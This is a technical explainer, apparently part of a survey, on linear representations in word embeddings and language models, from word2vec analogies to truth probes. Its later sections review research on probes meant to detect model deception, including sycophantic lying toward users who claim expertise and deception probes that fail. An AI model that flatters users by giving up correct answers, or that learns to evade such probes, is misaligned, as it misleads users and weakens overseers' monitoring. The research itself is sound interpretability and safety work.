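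The geometry explains why the rule matters so much. Let g be the offset from man to woman and q the offset from king to queen. The calculation ends at king + g, which is a distance of |g| from king and |g − q| from queen. If g and q are equally long, the result is closer to king than to queen whenever the angle between g and q is more than 60 degrees (a cosine below 0.5). Ranking words by cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking them by distance if their vectors are equally long. So the results without the rule suggest that the offsets for most pairs are only loosely similar.

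Loose agreement can still be far better than chance. In 300 dimensions, a common size for word vectors, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.06. Two gender offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would therefore be strong evidence of a shared gender component, even though they would fail the test without the rule.

Further experiments by Linzen are harder to reconcile with consistent offsets. He answered each question with the nearest neighbour of the third word, ignoring the other two. This scored 70 per cent on plurals, because "bananas" is usually the closest word to "banana". Subtracting the plural offset instead of adding it still scored 45 per cent. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the offsets are consistent, but it cut accuracy for American cities and their states from 69 to 17 per cent. Many cities share one state, so their offsets can't all be the same.

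The result also depends on which relations a test includes. GloVe, a 2014 method that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together, had a reported accuracy of 75 per cent on analogy questions. Lee and colleagues note that it scored below 30 per cent on BATS, a larger set of analogies from 2016. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the parallelogram model with people's judgments of which relations are alike, and also found that the model captured some relations better than others.

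### From ratios of probabilities to differences of vectors

Even loose agreement needs an explanation, because the training method makes no use of analogies. The inventors of GloVe first proposed an explanation based on probability ratios, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved a version of it for skip-gram with negative sampling.

Their proof starts from a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg. If training fits the data perfectly, the word vector x and the context vector w satisfy

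x·w = log [p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w))] − log k

The fraction is how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Its logarithm is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the equation for "king" removes everything that the two have in common:

(king − queen)·w = log [p(w | king) / p(w | queen)]

The difference between two word vectors therefore records how much more likely each context word is near one than near the other. Here are some invented probabilities of finding a context word near each of the four words:

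| Context word | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| throne | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

"She" is a tenth as likely near "king" as near "queen", and also a tenth as likely near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" is equally likely near either word in each pair. Since the ratios match, king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with the context vector of "she", and likewise with that of "throne". If the ratios match for every word in the vocabulary, and the context vectors span the space, the two differences must be equal.

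The royalty offset comes from the same table. "Throne" is 1,000 times as likely to appear near "king" as near "man", and 1,000 times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "woman", while "she" is two thirds as likely in both comparisons. A royalty direction in word2vec therefore summarizes how the words that appear near royal words differ from those that appear near similar words for commoners.

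An earlier derivation, by Arora and colleagues in 2016, treated text as generated by a topic that moves at random through the space. It assumed that word vectors point evenly in all directions, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that later measurements found skip-gram vectors don't. Their own proof avoids this assumption but requires a perfect fit, which real training never reaches.

They argue that the fit is best for words that often occur together, because training penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, analogies between common countries and their capitals were 95.4 per cent accurate, and these pairs occurred together a median of about 3,400 times. Analogies between countries and currencies were 9.2 per cent accurate, with a median of 19 co-occurrences. Words with several meanings also cause problems. The single vector for "queen" reflects text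 about monarchs, bees, chess and a rock band, and only some of that text has a counterpart in text about kings.

### Why the ratios match

The proof shows that matching ratios produce matching offsets, but it doesn't explain why language should have matching ratios. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from a simple model of words. Each word is a list of attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not and feminine or masculine, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others:

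P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × f_royalty(i, j) × f_gender(i, j) × …

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and each factor f depends only on the two words' values for one attribute. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so every other factor cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. "Man" and "woman" also differ only in gender, so their probabilities have the same ratio.

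Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for each attribute. Korchinski and colleagues prove that a large table of such logarithms, with a row and a column for every word, has only one independent pattern for each attribute, plus at most one constant pattern. Word vectors that reproduce the table therefore contain each attribute as a separate linear component, and the analogies are exact.

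Without the logarithm, the table also contains patterns for products of attributes, which can break analogies. Suppose royal words score +1 and others −1, and male words score +1 and female words −1. The product of the two scores is 1 for king, −1 for man, 1 for woman and −1 for queen. If a vector entry stored this product, king − man + woman would give 1 − (−1) + 1 = 3, but queen's value is −1. In tests on Wikipedia text, vectors built from the logarithms did better on analogies than vectors built from the raw values.

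The model also explains the surprising earlier finding that the analogies still work when researchers remove the text in which the paired words occur together. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries, only 256 of which are for pairs that differ in gender alone. Nearly all the evidence about gender is in the other entries, such as how often "king" and "queen" each occur near "she". When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for matching pairs to zero in the Wikipedia data, accuracy hardly changed.

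Karkada and colleagues (2025) studied how such vectors develop during training. According to Korchinski and colleagues, they found that the strongest patterns in the table already separate aspects of meaning, and that analogies become more accurate as the vectors include more of these patterns. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that predict the next token. It describes concepts as principal components of the training text's statistics, the patterns that account for most of their variation. Its exact solutions require a simpler loss than language models normally use.

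This partly answers a doubt from the first section, that the need to predict well explains which distinctions a network draws but not why it represents them along shared directions. In word vectors, shared directions follow if attributes independently affect which other words appear near a word. Royalty and gender are probably close to independent in this way, but many attributes aren't. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out words with several meanings and attributes that depend on one another.

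### King and queen in a large language model

Large language models also store a vector for each token, which they use to score how likely that token is to come next. Park, Choe and Veitch looked for concept directions among these vectors in Meta's Llama 2, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* and a longer 2024 paper. They defined a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are possible outputs that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen for gender. The average offset across pairs is the difference in means from the section on finding directions, applied to tokens.

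They distinguished three claims. The first is that all pairs for a concept have offsets along a shared direction, the second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector to the activations can change it. To connect these claims, Park and colleagues had to decide how to measure angles between token vectors, because the model's behaviour doesn't settle this. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the reason. Let λ be the final activation vector and γ the vector of a token. Any invertible matrix A can transform the token vectors if its inverse transpose transforms the activations:

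(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ

Every score, and so every probability, stays the same, while the angles between token vectors can change a great deal.

Park and colleagues wanted angles that reflect meaning. Gender and language can vary independently, for example, since a model can change "king" to "queen" or to the French "roi" without changing the other property. They called such concepts causally separable and required their directions to be perpendicular. A measure of angles that meets this requirement is a causal inner product, and the one they used is

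⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where the matrix Cov(γ) records how the entries of the token vectors vary, separately and together, across the vocabulary.

Suppose token vectors have two entries that vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. Let the offset from male to female words be u = (1, 2) and the offset from English to French words be v = (1, −2). Their ordinary dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so they appear to conflict. The causal inner product divides each term by the variance of its entry, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the concepts are perpendicular under it.

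The same matrix turns a token offset into a steering vector. Multiplying u by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives (1, 0.5). Adding this to the final activation vector raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and changes the score of French words relative to English ones by 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Adding u itself would raise the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 5, but would also lower the score of French words relative to English ones by 3. Yao and colleagues prove that a rule for turning probes into steering vectors needs a fixed way of measuring angles, and the causal inner product is one such choice. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

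According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues found directions in Llama 2 for gender, plurals, other changes in word form, translation from English to French, and the step from a country to its capital, but none for the step from a thing to its parts. Directions for causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product.

As with word2vec, the pair king and queen was evidence about gender. A test of royalty would need pairs such as man and king, boy and prince, or wife and queen. The last pair shows how hard it is to find two words that differ in only one respect. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises this as a general problem, since one pair of tokens can correspond to several concepts. The method also needs each word to be a single token, and truthfulness has no such pairs.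 The theory covers only the last layer, where the activation vector is multiplied by the token vectors, so it can't justify claims about directions in the middle of the network.

### The same geometry from random concepts

In a follow-up paper, Park and others applied the same transformation to categories and to concepts that contain one another, such as monarch and person. They reported that these concepts form regular shapes and are perpendicular in particular ways. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues tested how informative these right angles are. They found the same shapes and right angles for random concepts, and the same right angles even for concepts with opposite meanings.

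They blame the transformation, known as whitening, which rescales the space so that token vectors vary equally in every direction. If a few directions dominated the original vectors, many offsets would overlap along them, and whitening removes this overlap. The offsets are then nearly perpendicular whatever they mean, as random directions in a high-dimensional space are.

Whitening pushes cosines towards zero, which removes most of the support that right angles gave to the theory. The evidence that offsets for the same concept agree remains, because a clearly higher cosine between king − queen and man − woman can't be a by-product of whitening. A sensible control is to shuffle the pairs, for example by matching "king" with "aunt" and "man" with "actress". The shuffled pairs still differ in gender, so any agreement that disappears must have come from something else the original pairs shared.

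### Why some relations are linear and others are not

Language models also have to represent facts that relate one thing to another. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some of these relations have a simple linear form and others don't. For each of 24 relations, they took the model's middle-layer vector for the subject, s, and tried to predict the final vector that produces the answer, o:

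o ≈ Ws + b

If the matrix W left every vector unchanged, the relation would be a fixed offset b, as in word2vec. In general, W can also rotate and stretch vectors, so a relation can pass this test without having one consistent offset.

They fitted W and b on eight examples of each relation and used the result to edit the subject's vector. An edit succeeded if it changed the model's answer to that of a different subject, for example if the model said that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers occurred together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the answers alone.

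There also seemed to be a threshold above which edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The average pair had to occur together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a model reached this number early or late in training. Countries very often occur together with their capitals or largest cities, and these relations are linear, while the relation between a company and its chief executive, who occur together much less often, was one of the weakest.

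A model can know a relation even when the relation's linear form is weak. Given a few worked examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but edits succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average in the training data. The model presumably recalls these facts in a way that no single linear map captures, perhaps by storing each one separately.

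The country-currency relation makes the frequency explanation more plausible. It was among the worst relations in the Wikipedia word vectors, where the pairs were rare, but one of the better ones in OLMo, which trained on about two trillion tokens. The difference may also come from the method, because Merullo and colleagues used a linear map, which is more flexible than an offset.

Nobody changed the training text in this study, so the correlation doesn't show that co-occurrence makes a relation linear. Korchinski and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that it does, because their analogies still worked after they deleted exactly these co-occurrences. Pairs that often appear together also tend to share many other neighbours, which could be the main reason the relation is linear. Under either explanation, a royalty direction fitted on "king" and "queen" should be less reliable for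 rare titles such as "margravine".

### Rotations in place of offsets

Some relations may fail the offset test because they change vectors in a consistent way, but not by a fixed offset. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) proposes using rotations instead for embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. These vectors usually have length one, so they lie on a sphere, and adding a fixed offset moves them off it.

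Rotating a vector differs from adding a fixed step to it, as two points on a circle show. Rotating (1, 0) by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5), a step of (−0.13, 0.5). Rotating (0, 1) by the same angle gives (−0.5, 0.87), a step of (−0.5, −0.13). The two steps are at right angles, so their average matches neither.

Freenor and Alvarez worked with pairs of sentences, such as a statement and its negation. They measured the path along the sphere from the first sentence's embedding to the second's, rotated all the paths to start at the same point, and averaged them. To negate a new sentence, they rotated the average path to start at that sentence's embedding and followed it. Across three embedding models and seven languages, the predicted vectors for negation had an average cosine similarity of 0.788 with the real ones. They also tested politeness and the change from a statement to a condition.

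Freenor and Alvarez regard this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, with arcs in place of straight lines. This stretches the hypothesis considerably, because the step now depends on where it starts, so there is no single direction to project onto or add. The score is also hard to interpret. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors may start close together, as those of "king" and "queen" do, and a method that left the sentence unchanged might also score well. They compared rotations with average offsets and with a single rotation for all sentences, but neither comparison shows how much of the 0.788 comes from changing the sentence at all.

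## Truthfulness and the search for a truth direction

Truth is a property of a whole statement, so researchers usually look for its direction in the activation vector at the statement's last token, or in the average of the vectors across its tokens. They fit a linear probe to these vectors, using statements labelled true or false.

A direction that separates these labels might track whether a statement is true in the world, whether the model takes it to be true, whether it is what the user expects, or whether it is worded like a typical true sentence. These agree on simple facts, so a good test has to include cases where they differ:

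| Statement and setting | True in the world | Taken as true by the model | Expected by the user | Worded like a typical truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia", after a request for a fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Canberra is not the capital of Japan", after the same request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A common error that the model learned from its training text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
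| "Canberra is the capital of Australia", after a request to lie | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A network's only information about the world comes from its training text and its prompt, so no direction can track the truth where both are wrong. To detect lies, researchers need a direction for what the model represents as true, because a lie, on a common definition, is a statement the speaker believes to be false.

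### Early truth probes

In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels. It uses pairs made of a statement and its negation, exactly one of which is true. If a probe gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, training reduces

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The method also subtracts each group's average activation beforehand, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "not".

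However, any property that exactly one statement in each pair has, such as agreement with an opinion in the prompt, would satisfy this loss as well as truth does. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits the method with showing that models represent the facts even when they generate a wrong answer. Most later work uses labels because they are easy to obtain, and *Correctness Is a Direction* needs only fifty labelled examples to compute a difference in means.

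Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to labelled statements in 2023 and found that a direction from one dataset often worked on another. Garg later compared their results with those of a classifier that uses only the statements' wording. Within most of the datasets, this classifier's accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.65, so wording was little or no help. But the classifier reached 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller, probably because "ninety-one is larger than" nearly always begins a true sentence. High probe scores within those two datasets are therefore almost no evidence of a truth direction.

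Transfer between datasets is a better test, because most cues from wording don't carry over. These are the accuracies for the wording classifier and for Marks and Tegmark's probes on two sizes of Llama 2, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish words and their English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
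| Locations of cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Locations of cities, plain only | Negated locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes learned more than wording, since number comparisons and translations share almost no words. In the last row, the wording classifier got every statement wrong, because the words that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false. The smaller model's probe was wrong nearly as often, so it had probably learned something like the size of the first number. Training the probe on both kinds of comparison rules out that shortcut.

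Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar weakness in non-linear classifiers that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on a model's activations. The classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements they had learned from. This is strong evidence against treating the classifiers' output as the model's beliefs, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France should reject the claim that it isn't.

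### Why truth probes invert on negations

Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024. They described the activation vector of a statement as approximately

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is an average vector, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. (In this formula, both can have any length.)

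The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". So for statements about cities, t_P tracks whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence says it is. The Othello probes had the same problem, since the meaning of a direction for a disc's colour also depended on a second property.

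Among plain statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P, so this is the direction that a difference in means finds. Among negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. The probe's success on negations depends on the dot product of the two:

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative and the probe labels true negations false and false ones true. If they are equally long, the probe can't separate true negations from false ones. Training on plain and negated statements together solves the problem, because the t_P parts cancel and leave t_G.

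Bürger and colleagues concentrated on one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the two directions through all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a logistic probe at each layer on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes separated new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layer 4 to layer 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false negation above every true one. Probes in the middle layers began to rank them correctly.

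The balance between the two directions changed as the formula would require. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, t_G accounted for the larger share, and t_P's share was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the computation. The model seems to compute first whether Paris and France belong together and then whether the whole sentence is true.

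An early failure, such as a probe at layer 8 that inverts on negations, therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth, because a usable one may appear a few layers later. When tested only on plain statements, a probe at layer 4 looks as good as one at layer 20, although only the later one is closely related to truth.

### Statements that need counting or arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Their factual statements ranged from the location of one city to "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Their arithmetic statements had one to three operations. False equations were off by at most 10, so that the error wasn't obvious.

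Probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers on statements that gave a single location, negated one, or joined two with "and". For arithmetic and for counting among five cities, the truth direction appeared in much later layers and was weaker. A probe trained and tested on five-city statements reached an AUROC of about 0.82. With two cities, the AUROC was close to 1, but the model could check whether both were in the country without counting. Nearly all of the drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three.

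The direction also accounted for less of the variation in the activations. At layer 25, its share was 17 per cent for single locations, but only about 1 per cent for counting among five cities and for equations with one operation.

Probes transferred poorly from easy to hard statements. A probe trained on two-city statements reached only 0.57 on five-city statements, and one trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts was sometimes much better. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on the three kinds of location statement, although these statements have almost nothing in common with the equations except that they can be true or false.

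Poulis and colleagues interpret the failures as a limit on how universal truth directions are. But they didn't measure whether the models themselves could classify these statements correctly. If Llama miscounts the German cities in a list, a direction that represents the model's own classification should give the wrong answer too. The probe's errors could then come from the difficulty of the task, and the direction might still represent the model's classification faithfully. Comparing the probe's outputs with the model's own answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the drop.

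In another experiment, Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took activations from the new final token. For simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. With the question added, a probe for equations with one operation transferred perfectly to simple facts. The improvement varied between models. In Google's Gemma 2 models, probes trained on counting improved more than probes trained on arithmetic.

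Control experiments suggest that the question alone did not cause the change, because the directions closely matched the original ones when the prompt kept the question but left out "Answer:". The change may instead come from reading the activations at a point where the model is about to give a verdict. If so, a model could have one direction for the truth of a sentence it has just read and another for the verdict it is about to give.

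### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, kept the statements easy and varied what made them true. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as that water boils at 100°C at sea level
- logical, such as that if a = b and b = c, then a = c
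- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, in which the assistant judges whether a described action is wrong

With Llama 3.3 70B, a logistic probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also transferred to fiction, where statements such as those about Frodo describe events that never happened. A direction that worked for both fact and fiction could not strictly track truth in the world. It might track whether a statement fits what the model has learned about its subject.

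The same probes failed almost entirely on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then asked again, with an introduction in which the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and named an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case that had the same introduction and question, but in which the user named the model's original answer.

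The model agreed with the user in both members of each pair, so what the user expected can't distinguish them. They differ only in the model's earlier answer, which makes the test well suited to directions for what the model represents as true. Ordinary truth probes nearly failed it. However, the user's claimed expertise might have changed what the model represents as true, in which case the new answer was not a lie. The model switched answers in only 8.5 per cent of cases, and less often when it had been confident, but this would be true whether it was flattering the user or had been persuaded. The results hardly changed when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but a model can also be persuaded to abandon a correct answer.

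The other kind was expectation-inverted lying. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because they went against the user's request. With these labels, the AUROC would be 0 for a perfect probe for literal truth and 1 for a perfect probe for the user's expectations. A result near 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction must have weakened the literal truth signal or mixed it with something else. Calling this a failure to detect lies is also odd, since many people would not call a true statement a lie just because someone had asked for a false one.

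Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all their datasets together. It did about as well on each as the best probe for that dataset alone, including both kinds of lie. They concluded that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain had failed to find it.

### Comparing probes by their scores

Researchers have often compared truth probes by the cosine similarity of their directions. Azizian and colleagues, for instance, reported in 2025 that truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is misleading here. The activations had 8,192 entries, but most of their variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining directions and still give the same answers, because the activations hardly vary there.

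They used a covariance-weighted cosine instead, also called the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have two entries that vary independently, with variances 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, so their outputs mostly agree on these data.

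Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on the other with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. It also avoids the units problem that Yao and colleagues raised about comparing directions. Doubling the second entry of every activation halves the second weight of each probe and quadruples that entry's variance, so the weighted cosine stays the same.

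The R² of 0.98 is less surprising given how the measure is defined. Its numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. If the probe trained on the test domain separates true from false almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate closely with that probe's must do well too. Ying and colleagues found nearly the same relationship in simulated data unrelated to truth. The measure is a good way to compare probes, but its accuracy is weak evidence about how models represent truth.

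It weakens one argument for many separate truth directions, because two directions can have an ordinary cosine near zero and still transfer well. But it doesn't explain away poor transfer, which is measured directly from the scores.

### One direction or many

The probe trained on everything could succeed even if the model had no single truth direction. Suppose true and false statements differ by (1, 0) in one domain and by (0, 1) in another. These two directions are orthogonal, yet the direction (1, 1) separates true from false in both domains. In a high-dimensional space, a single probe can combine many unrelated directions in this way.

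This objection doesn't apply to the five kinds of truth, because a probe trained on only one of them worked on the rest, so they must share some structure. But probes trained on ordinary statements failed to transfer to sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, so the successful joint probe could easily be a combination of separate directions.

Ying and colleagues believe that both sides are partly right. In their spectrum hypothesis, general directions, domain-specific directions, and directions shared by some domains all exist in the same space. To find the domain-specific directions, they trained a probe on all domains, projected out its direction, and repeated this with what remained. After removing the more general directions, they trained new probes on single domains. These mostly remained accurate on their own domain but fell to near chance on the others.

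A second experiment looked for directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. Ying and colleagues removed everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind, such as fictional truth, and then trained new probes on the others. Each new probe was still perfect on its own kind but transferred to only some of the others, and which ones it failed on depended on which kind the researchers had removed. In a simple model of these results, most of the capacity lay in directions shared by three to six kinds of truth. That model is at best a rough approximation, because it treats AUROC scores as sums of contributions from separate subspaces, but the selective failures are difficult to explain with a single truth direction.

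Steering gave another reason to distinguish general from specific directions. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction to the output of layer 15. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. On questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the effects were about +0.10 and −0.11. The specific directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, and the wrong one more so.

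The two-entry example suggests why, since a factual question needs a shift along (1, 0), but steering along (1, 1) also adds (0, 1), which belongs to the other domain. The general direction included variation related to sycophancy, which has little to do with recalling facts, and steering along the specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction might be useful for monitoring even if the model never uses it as a unit. The steering effects are all small, however. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05, and steering hardly helped when the model had preferred the wrong answer.

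### What post-training changes

Sycophancy became more distinct from other untruths after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text into an assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for both Llama 70B and Llama 8B before post-training, but 0.62 for the 70B chat version and 0.59 for the 8B chat version. The weighted cosine between the probes was also lower in the chat versions.

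They suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. If the model no longer represents agreeing with a mistaken user as stating a falsehood, whatever discourages falsehoods may discourage such agreement less. The order could also be reversed, because training that rewards agreement would probably change both behaviour and geometry. The result is less consistent in Qwen models, where it appeared only when Ying and colleagues fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights. Even without post-training, an AUROC of 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector.

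### How a truth direction could arise in training

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a model trained only to predict text learns to distinguish true statements from false ones because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A claim that the moon landing was a hoax makes a subsequent claim that the earth is flat more likely, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

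As evidence, they counted events that annotators had marked as certainly false in news articles. If such events occurred independently, both events would be false in 0.044 per cent of pairs. The actual rate for pairs within the same article was 0.09 per cent, about twice as high. This support is rather indirect, because an event usually gets this label when the article presents it as not having happened, so an accurate report that a strike didn't take place would be included.

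They then built a world in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can improve its prediction of the last token by checking whether the first pair is correct. When there are many possible attributes, the saving in bits per example is

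H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

A transformer with one layer is enough to do this. Let e stand for the direction of a subject and u for the direction that raises the score of an attribute. For each subject, attention adds the attribute that the model has memorised and subtracts the subject. For each attribute, it adds the subject to which the attribute belongs and subtracts the attribute. If all these contributions have strength 1, the totals are:

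- France, Paris: −e_France + u_Paris + e_France − u_Paris = 0
- France, Rome: −e_France + u_Paris + e_Italy − u_Rome, a vector of length 2

The first pair cancels because the text matches the model's memory. At this point no single direction separates true from false pairs, because each false pair leaves a different remainder and the remainders average to zero. A normalisation step then divides the vector by its length. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 1 and a false pair leaves a remainder of length 2. After a true pair the total length is 1, so the rest is unchanged. After a false pair the total length is √(1 + 4) = 2.24, so the rest shrinks to 0.45. Any component shared by all examples is now larger after true pairs, and a linear probe can use it to detect truth. After a false pair, the scores for the next attribute shrink by the same factor, which appropriately makes the model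 less confident.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a model with 512 subjects and 99 per cent true examples, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared suddenly after around 7,500. Small transformers that also had MLP layers went through the same two stages when trained on pairs of English sentences, although each learned only one relation, such as where people work.

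The full-sized Llama 3 8B behaved partly as the hypothesis predicts. The correct answer to a question about someone's language was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements at layer 11 usually raised that probability again. The direction and the questions came from the same relation, so this agrees with Ying and colleagues' finding that steering works better within one domain. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several that could produce a truth direction, and they don't claim that Llama uses the same cancellation.

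In the toy world, "true" means only that an attribute usually follows a subject in the training text. If the text repeated an error often enough, the same cancellation would occur, and the direction would mark the error as true. Such a direction would track what the model has memorised. It would also carry information about the source of a text, because the model uses it to predict what an accurate or inaccurate writer will say next.

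### Lying and playing a part

The connection between truth and source matters for lie detection, because an assistant can speak as an inaccurate character on request. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions in eight deceptive roles, such as spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as fact-checker. The main direction of variation between the roles' average activations separated the two groups. They then projected activations from five datasets of deceptive and honest answers onto the three main directions and trained probes on the projections. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones. An honesty probe may therefore partly detect the kind of character the model is playing.

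Some common training data vary the character the model is asked to play but keep the statement the same. In the setup that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes, the model starts the same sentence about blue whales after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. Because the words are identical, a probe can only learn the difference that the instruction made. The paper reports that its probes detected deceptive intent rather than particular content. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that one type of probe responded to a deceptive prompt even when the output happened to be correct. Such a probe could still warn that a model is operating under deceptive instructions, but it doesn't test whether a statement is false.

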